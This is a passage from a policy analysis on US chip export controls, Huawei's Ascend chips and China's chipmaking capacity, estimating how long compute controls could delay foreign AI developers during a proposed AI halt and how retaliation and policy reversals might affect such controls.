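The B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the Ascend but reads its memory only twice as fast, so the Ascend is more competitive at running models than at training them. The first Ascend units may be weaker than the table suggests, because Epoch AI assumes those shipping in 2026 have 96 GB of memory. Epoch AI also assumed a price of $20,000 for the Ascend, at which the two chips offered the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, the B300 offers nearly twice as much.

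Huawei's newest chip has less computing power than the 910C, as measured by TPP. But it supports lower-precision arithmetic, and Huawei has brought its programming model closer to Nvidia's. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations. Even so, Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, until the end of 2028.

### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

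Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip cannot match Nvidia's, according to the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips optically and has the arithmetic speed of about 300 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips has the speed of about 180 H100s.

The Huawei system, however, draws roughly 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for the Nvidia rack. It uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need about 190 megawatts if built from CloudMatrix systems and 80 if built from Nvidia racks. That difference would be a serious handicap in Virginia, but it matters less in China, which, as Chan notes, added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone.

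Size also makes communication between chips harder. In an Nvidia rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod, and eight pods in all. Data travelling between distant chips passes through links that many others share. Developers can arrange a model so that the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips, but this takes good software, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the whole system performs. A larger system also has more chips and links that can fail during a run.

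In theory, ten Huawei SuperPoDs could complete 10^26 operations in about 70 days at 40% of their top speed, or 140 days at 20%. They would contain about 82,000 Ascend 950 chips, less than a tenth of the number Huawei is making this year.

### Which models developers have trained on Chinese chips

The best-documented large runs are Huawei's own. In 2025 its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters that they trained on 13.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

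6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

about a ninth of 10^26. So Chinese chips can support a long training run of considerable size. Pangu Ultra was not at the frontier, though, and its developers could call on the people who designed the hardware.

Huawei also sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's CANN software and considers CANN years behind CUDA, its Nvidia equivalent.

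There is no well-documented case of a frontier-class model trained from start to finish on Chinese chips. This is weaker evidence that it can't be done than it might seem, because the best Chinese developers have been able to rent or buy Nvidia chips and had little reason to work through the problems of using others. A halt with strict controls would give them a strong reason, and they could share what they learned with Huawei. The DeepSeek failure also involved an older generation of chips. It would be unwise to base a halt on the assumption that nobody can train a frontier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, though a first attempt might well delay a developer by several months.

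### Controls on the machines

Controls on chipmaking equipment apply earlier in the supply chain than controls on chips. The first Trump administration kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, and the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted other advanced tools. SMIC still has many foreign DUV machines.

China is trying to replace imported DUV and EUV lithography machines with its own. SMIC has begun testing a DUV machine from Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to free SMIC from its present limits before 2030. A prototype has to print a pattern only once, whereas a production machine has to print thousands of wafers a week with errors of a few nanometres.

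The foreign machines also need regular servicing by the companies that built them. US firms may not service the tools in China's advanced factories, but in 2025 ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC used for advanced chips, according to Rhodium Group. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, says that ending the servicing of DUV machines could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. Ending it would plausibly degrade the fleet, since few firms can repair a lithography machine's lasers and optics. The timing is a guess, because Chinese engineers would strip some machines for parts and learn to fix others, as repair shops in Shenzhen have done with Nvidia's chips.

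The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would end that servicing by law. It would prohibit the sale or servicing of "chokepoint" equipment, including immersion DUV machines (the most capable DUV machines), anywhere in a country of concern, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. It would also apply stricter limits to every factory run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory companies CXMT and YMTC. Covering whole companies would make it harder for SMIC to buy a machine for an old production line and move it to an advanced one. Including CXMT matters most for AI because CXMT's expansion is the most likely way out of the memory shortage.

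The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the MATCH Act on 22 April. The committee softened the treatment of one type of etching tool but left the DUV ban and the five companies in place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Senate's defence authorisation bill would include the Act, the Chip Security Act and a third chip bill. The agreement that Senator Scott accepted on 3 December appears to cover the same three bills, but the Act was not yet law. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington extended its own to their companies, and the Dutch prime minister was still appealing to Congress against it on 4 December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten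 takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that no later president could reverse the controls alone. That would help a government that wanted to hold China back for a long time, but it would be awkward for one that hoped to offer Beijing machines in exchange for a mutual halt.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Chan supports selective export controls but thinks they may accelerate the growth of China's chip industry over the medium and long term. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. After American rules, and later Beijing's own curbs on buying Nvidia chips, removed that competition, Huawei could expect $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, which it can spend on developing better chips. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in its software and help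 correct them, much as American developers did for Nvidia. On this view, if the United States had kept selling, China would now depend more on American chips and be more vulnerable to a sudden cut-off at the start of a halt.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the US imposed controls. China founded Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls probably made this effort more urgent and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. But Rhodium Group doubts that renewed US sales would undo these effects, because Chinese companies would still prepare for the next ban. If Washington allowed better chips into China each time Huawei improved, as the Trump administration seemed inclined to do in 2025, Beijing would have another reason to fund Huawei.

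While memory is scarce, Huawei can't quickly make more Ascend chips, so extra demand mostly raises their price, as it did in the summer of 2026. The higher revenue may pay for new factories, but those take years to build and need machines that the equipment controls restrict.

The argument that export controls push China towards self-sufficiency is much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia chips sold in China take customers from Huawei, whereas lithography machines sold to SMIC help it make more chips for Huawei to sell. Equipment controls also have a long-term drawback, because they create business for Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. Selling China chips to keep it dependent until a halt begins is a flawed plan, because those chips would still be in Chinese data centres afterwards, and most of them would run for years.

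### A halt of one year and a halt of five

The two sides make nearly the same prediction for a one-year halt. Because an Ascend takes about eight months to make, most of the chips Huawei finished in 2027 would come from wafers that SMIC had started before the halt or in its first few months. Neither new equipment controls nor a surge in Chinese investment would affect those chips much. Huawei's output with Chinese memory is about 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, including the 950PRs. If the number of 950PRs stayed the same and CXMT expanded as planned, a reasonable guess for 2027 is 500,000 to 1 million. That would increase the 3.5 million already inside China by 14% to 29%, before counting Cambricon and others. Chinese research would go 7% to 13% faster, by the rough square-root relation used earlier.

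SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then use Chinese HBM to make the equivalent of just under 1 million H100 chips a year. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for China, in which memory production keeps growing, that figure reaches 12 to 18 million in 2030. One year of Huawei's production would then provide three to five times all the computing power inside China today. By 2030 Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, which would let it fit more transistors into a chip without EUV machines.

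Supporters of the self-sufficiency argument would expect something like that scenario and say the controls had hastened it. Supporters of the reply would expect limits on memory and equipment to keep output well below it. Much depends on whether CXMT can keep buying and maintaining foreign machines. If the MATCH Act or something like it held Huawei at about 1 million a year from 2028, Chinese production would add roughly 4.5 million H100 equivalents during a five-year halt beginning in 2027. In the optimistic scenario, production in 2030 and 2031 alone would add at least 24 million. Restrictions on lithography machines and their repair would therefore do almost nothing for a one-year halt, but a five-year halt would depend on them. They would have to start early because they take years to have much effect.

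## How long a foreign developer could be held back

A foreign developer that can't get new chips can still train on the ones it has, and better algorithms let those chips do more each year. The length of any delay therefore depends on how much compute a frontier model needs and how fast that amount is falling.

### What a frontier model needs

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their day, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic disclosed this on 4 December, the day its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay on how companies could measure progress in order to limit it. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argued that algorithms had improved so quickly that training compute had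 become a poor guide to a model's abilities. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

About 29,000 H100s can do that much computation in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. China has more than a hundred times as many H100 equivalents within its borders.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26, and that with newer methods a model of that quality would now need about 10^26. He expects the company's next model to be larger and to take around 1.5 × 10^27. Training it would occupy 430,000 H100s, an eighth of the computing power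 inside China, for 100 days.

Well-documented Chinese training runs have been much smaller. The chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 come to about 4 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of top speed. Moonshot stated in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time, so at six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Both models are now old, and their successors probably took more computation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A Chinese developer without help from American models might therefore need more computation than Anthropic did for the same result. A reasonable guess for a Chinese model near the frontier today is between 10^25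 and a few times 10^26 operations.

Controls that apply only above 10^26 operations would miss much of this. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for American safety rules. About 2,900 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, and a Chinese company renting just under the limit in the November 2026 rule could do so in about a year.

### Everything besides the final run

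The final training run uses a small part of a frontier company's compute. Pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, once took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating training data with other models, and official counts often leave this compute out.

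Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal without a new pretraining run. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but 机器之心 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. A foreign developer could also use reinforcement learning to improve published weights.

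Experiments probably take more compute than any single training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that. Some of the rest pays for serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses the example of a company that devotes 66% of its compute to making its models more capable. If Anthropic did the same, its research would cost about $6.6 billion a quarter, enough to rent 1.5 million H100s around the clock at $2 per chip-hour.

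The roughly 3.5 million H100 equivalents inside China could support only two research programmes the size of Anthropic's, even if nobody used the chips for anything else. Controls could therefore keep a Chinese developer from doing research on that scale, but they could hardly stop it from completing a final training run. A developer that mainly copies others also needs fewer experiments than one that has to find out what works.

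### A formula for the delay

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They then modelled capability as

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + algorithmic quality.

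Among the most capable models, algorithmic quality rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

This number is very uncertain because it depends on the 0.168, which Ho and colleagues took from three families of four Meta Llama models each. Two of the families imply a g of 4 or 5, and the third implies 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best algorithms for their time, whether or not those models were the most capable, their central estimate was 9.

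Suppose that controls leave a developer with 1/k of the compute it would otherwise have had. It can reach the same capability once its algorithms are k times as efficient, which takes t years, where g^t = k. Therefore

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g.

For a tenfold cut and g = 6, the delay is 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If the developer's remaining compute also doubles every year, what it can achieve grows by a factor of 6 × 2 = 12, and the delay falls to 11 months. The table shows the delay in months for other values:

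| Yearly growth in what the developer can achieve | Compute halved | Cut to a quarter | Cut to a tenth | Cut to a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 25 | 37 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| 12 (6, with compute doubling) | 3 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| 36 (6 squared) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in compute, so each further cut adds less delay than its size suggests. Going from half the compute to a tenth removes four-fifths of what was left, but adds about 11 months at g = 6.

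The United States also could not cut China's computing power tenfold in the near future. Suppose it ended all rentals, smuggling and legal imports on 1 January 2027. A year later, after some chips had worn out and Huawei had made new ones, China would have roughly 3.7 to 4.2 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress forecast from earlier trends. That would cut China's computing power by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and delay it by five to six months at g = 6, or eight to ten months at g = 3. A tenfold cut is more realistic for a developer that rents nearly all its chips, such as a European start-up, if the United States were willing to have the developer's cloud accounts closed.

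China could also offset a cut by concentrating its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough compute to match its American rivals. Giving a laboratory five times its present share of Chinese chips would offset a fivefold cut, which the formula equates to an 11-month delay. CSIS expected this strategy to fail by about 2030, when it thought a single frontier model would take millions of chips. Anthropic's disclosure makes a need for that many chips less likely, at least for the final training run.

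### Would efficiency keep improving at the same rate?

The formula treats g as a constant that controls don't affect. In fact, developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

This is close to the square-root relation used earlier. With the same staff and a tenth of the research compute, progress would slow to 10^(−0.45), or about 35%, of its former rate. If a developer made all its discoveries itself, g would fall from 6 to about 1.9, and a tenfold cut would delay it by 43 months instead of 15.

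Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so slower compute growth slows capability gains both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. Their model excludes rapid AI self-improvement without more chips, a possibility that is one of the main reasons people want a halt.

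However, some important discoveries have needed very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much was used to develop methods found in leading open models. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the central calculations in a language model, took 6.2 × 10^20 operations, which one H100 could do in 18 days. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training among many chips, took a negligible amount. No plausible embargo could prevent research that needs so little compute.

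But a method invented with little compute may still need large training runs to be useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer limited to smaller runs would benefit less from such a technique, even if the technique were published.

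*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slow progress at small scale. Patel and Han trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods, so 1.9 is probably too low for a frontier developer. It may be closer for one that has few chips and must rely on what others publish.

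Publication works in the other direction too, because a developer cut off from chips still gets other people's discoveries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If half of a Chinese developer's efficiency gains come from elsewhere, and a tenfold cut slows only the half it produces itself, the delay is about 23 months, between the 15-month and 43-month figures.

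The effect of AI that does research is harder to predict. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the increase. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, g would rise from 6 to 36, and a tenfold cut would delay a foreign developer by only eight months. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

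AI systems that do research also need chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased its research compute to match its faster staff, and that accounting for this increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI that made engineers 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because they still had to wait for experiments. If AI did nearly all the research, a cut in compute would reduce both terms in Tadepalli's model, and a developer with a tenth of the chips might work at close to a tenth of the speed. So research by AI could raise g a great deal for a company with plenty of chips but much less for a developer under an embargo.

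### What changes when American companies stop

Chinese developers currently learn from competitors who keep moving ahead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a government considering a slowdown should ask how the gap would change if American developers slowed. They separate what Chinese companies produce with their own chips, staff and data from what those companies get from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and research help from American models.

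Lifland and colleagues expect pacing at home to slow China by reducing the efficiency gains it draws from new American work, since there would be weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. If half of China's efficiency gains depended on that work and a halt removed all of them, g would fall from 6 to √6, or about 2.4. A tenfold cut in compute would then hold China back 31 months instead of 15. Nobody has measured the share, and some American work would still reach China, because a halt on frontier developers wouldn't stop American universities from publishing.

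Most of the evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes less compute than discovering good answers through reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the compute used in the final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. A developer that distils heavily may therefore improve faster than a g of 6 implies.

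Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" for the country's AI companies, and a former ByteDance researcher who said that laboratories use it to avoid building their own data pipelines. These statements are stronger evidence than the accusation, since neither source had an obvious reason to flatter American companies. But Anthropic selected them, and neither shows how many months distillation saves.

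American companies can probably block many of the fraudulent accounts. It is harder to stop Chinese developers from buying other people's conversations with American models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Anthropic also points out that distillation needs compute, so tighter chip controls would make it less effective.

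During a halt, Chinese developers could keep using distillation to learn from existing American models until they had caught up with them. The simplest version of a pause might make this easier, because American companies that had to spend all their compute on outside customers would cut prices and accept more of them. Distillation would become much less useful as Chinese models approached the level of the American ones, so the slowdown that Lifland and colleagues expect would come mostly when Chinese developers had nearly caught up. To bring it about sooner, the US government would have to restrict foreign access to models that are already on sale.

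Stolen weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief would need no compute to train the model. A stolen model now falls behind within months, but during a halt it would remain among the best in the world, and the thief could keep improving it. This makes Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to work on protecting its weights, relevant to a halt. Unpublished methods are also worth stealing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Developers would produce fewer new secrets during a halt, but they would still need to protect the existing ones.

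The main counter-argument is that Chinese laboratories depend less on American ideas than American companies believe. Chan writes that the chip shortage forced them to find their own algorithmic and engineering solutions. DeepSeek's work on V3 is an example, and other developers have since copied parts of it. If most Chinese progress came from such work, a US halt would slow it very little.

Astral Codex Ten disputes that the chip shortage made Chinese developers unusually efficient, and finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 were more efficient than American ones. This counters the claim that controls backfire, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers depend on American work, because a laboratory can match its rivals' efficiency either by copying them or by being equally inventive. Both probably contribute, and a halt would be the first real test of how much each does.

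### Published estimates of the lead

Several authors have estimated how far ahead the American advantage in compute keeps American developers. The table compares their figures with the formula at g = 6:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparisons by Raschka and Epoch AI | Published models in 2026 | 3–4 months |
| Formula, with Parrack's ratio for single laboratories | 3.5 times the compute | 8 months |
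| Formula, with Parrack's ratio for whole countries | 9 times the compute | 15 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 times the compute | 1–2 years |
| Anthropic | 2028, if the US closes the gaps in chip controls and curbs distillation | 12–24 months |

The formula gives Astral Codex Ten's range when g is between about 3 and 10. Anthropic's estimate is similar but depends on policies that the United States has only partly adopted. The company also has a commercial interest in the matter, and its explanation of the lead has shifted. In May 2026 it wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute, while Kaplan wrote in December that algorithms had been the main source in recent years. The two statements may refer to different periods, but Kaplan's implies a higher g and thus a shorter lead from the same chips.

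The measured lead of three months is less than half the eight months that the formula gives for single laboratories. Distillation, smuggled chips and shared research could explain the difference. The measured lead is also smaller partly because benchmarks of published models leave out the models that American companies keep private. On Anthropic's index, the company's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Anthropic's published models had gained 9.5 points between June and November, or 1.9 a month, so the internal model was about three and a half months ahead. Adding that to the public lead gives six and a half months, which is much closer to the formula's figure. However, Chinese companies may also have unpublished models, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones private.

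### Catching up with a frontier that stands still

These leads apply while both American and foreign developers are making progress. If American developers stopped, their lead would shrink every month, and a government would want to know how long it would last.

The work by Ho and colleagues allows a rough answer. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3. A developer whose compute stayed constant would therefore move at about 55% of the usual pace. Strict controls would come close to this in China, where Huawei's chips would little more than replace worn-out ones in the first year. The next table shows how many months a Chinese developer would need to draw level:

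| Starting lag | No new controls | Constant compute | Constant compute, efficiency gains halved | Constant compute, efficiency gains doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (published models) | 3 | 5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 6.5 months (with unpublished US models) | 6.5 | 12 | 24 | 6 |

The first column applies if Chinese developers keep up their recent pace. The third might apply if a halt cut off much of what they learn from American companies, and the last if their own AI systems sped up their research. All the figures are based on trends up to 2025, and METR's findings suggest that progress has since accelerated.

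The numbers do not suggest that the controls could *stop* foreign development. A single frontier run needs too few chips for the controls to prevent it, and even in the most favourable column, a Chinese developer eventually catches up. Under the present rules, developers in friendly countries would not face even that delay.

Delay is much more plausible. Compute controls alone might add two to six months, and a halt that also slowed Chinese efficiency gains might bring the total to a year or two, the period Amodei hoped for. This requires nearly complete enforcement, and a single theft of model weights could undo it.

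How much the delay grows matters more for leverage than how long it is in the first year. If China's supply would otherwise have kept nearly doubling, strict controls would leave it with about a quarter of the supply it would otherwise have had by the end of 2028. At g = 6, the delay would grow from five or six months to about nine. Beijing would lose more the longer it held out, if it expected the controls to last.

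## Retaliation, policy reversals and bargaining

Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that strict American controls would last. Between August 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration relaxed three restrictions on exports to China. It had imposed two of them itself, and neither lasted five months. Controls that accompanied a halt would have to last a year or more, despite stronger opposition from China and from American companies that want to sell there.

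### Three restrictions and how they ended

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. In August it agreed to license them again, along with AMD's MI308, and the companies agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from those sales, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025). Trump had first asked for 20% but settled for less after negotiating with Jensen Huang, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Matt Pottinger, who helped design the first Trump administration's China policy, and others called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in an open letter quoted in Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). The payment did not address the military concerns behind the restriction.

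The second restriction, the affiliates rule, closed a gap in the Entity List that had often let a listed company buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. From the end of September 2025, BIS automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned in total by listed companies. China responded in October with new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and missiles. On 30 October the two governments agreed in South Korea to suspend both measures, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks when the suspension began.

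The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the restrictions to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Just before that date, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed their return to 10 January 2027.

The third reversal concerned the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that American companies could sell it to China if the government received 25% of the revenue (FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025)). The Carnegie Endowment saw nothing that he had gained in return, since he had already won a trade truce in October without offering chips.

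In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on these main conditions:

- The chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes, but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are at most half of those to customers in the United States.
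- The sales do not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- The Chinese buyer checks who uses the chips remotely, and the seller gives BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory tests the chips in the United States before export.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings the chips through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff. None of the conditions limits the size of the model a buyer may train. The condition about American orders would become easier to meet during a halt, because American developers would probably order fewer chips. If the government imposed a halt without changing the January rule, it could therefore end up approving more sales to China.

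The administration still kept Blackwell chips out of legal trade with China, and in November 2026 it restricted remote access. But policy depends heavily on which officials prevail. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Schifrin (2026) reports in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* that by November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was publicly accusing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips from China.

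### What Beijing can withhold

China refines most of the world's rare earths and dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radar, fibre optics and some chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the truce. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (People's Daily, 2026).

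According to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), China has likewise extended its suspension of extra tariffs, port fees and measures against more than two dozen American companies and organisations. Both governments have been extending the truce about two months at a time. When they did so in September, American officials complained that China was delivering fewer rare earths than it had promised (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026).

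The remote access rule gave Beijing an occasion to use these powers. BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and the next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days later, Xi Jinping received Trump warmly in Shenzhen. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban.

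One explanation is that Beijing expects to get more from Trump than from his officials. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), called him "Xi's best option" and thought Beijing urgently wanted to stop further export controls. Another is that Beijing still has time to retaliate before the rule has its full effect. The truce expires on 10 January and the mineral suspension on 27 January, both before the 17 February deadline by which data centres serving Chinese customers need licences.

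China's restraint in November is weak evidence of what it would do during a halt, because a package that ended legal chip sales, rentals and the servicing of lithography machines would do it much more harm than the November rule. The retaliation would fall largely on American carmakers and arms manufacturers, which have no particular interest in whether anyone trains a larger model and would ask the government to settle quickly, as they presumably did in October 2025. To hold out for a year, the United States would need stocks of the materials China withheld or other suppliers, and it could not build refineries as quickly as it could write export rules.

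The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the H200 decision to American fear of disrupted trade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) argues that Washington will probably not commit fully to either strict controls or open sales, partly because of concern about retaliation.

### The chips that Beijing turned away

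China has also limited its own purchases. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips in September 2025. The H200 was a harder test of this policy because it was a much better chip than the H20 and Chinese companies wanted it.

The United States approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If all of them had been H200s and had arrived, they would have added about a quarter to the 3.5 million H100 equivalents inside China. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August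 Beijing began licensing imports case by case, while requiring companies to keep most of the chips the United States allows them to buy outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of these sales in the quarter to 25 October, equivalent to 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Either the Hong Kong stock is smaller than reported or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that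 the company was no longer shipping such chips to China, but did not explain why.

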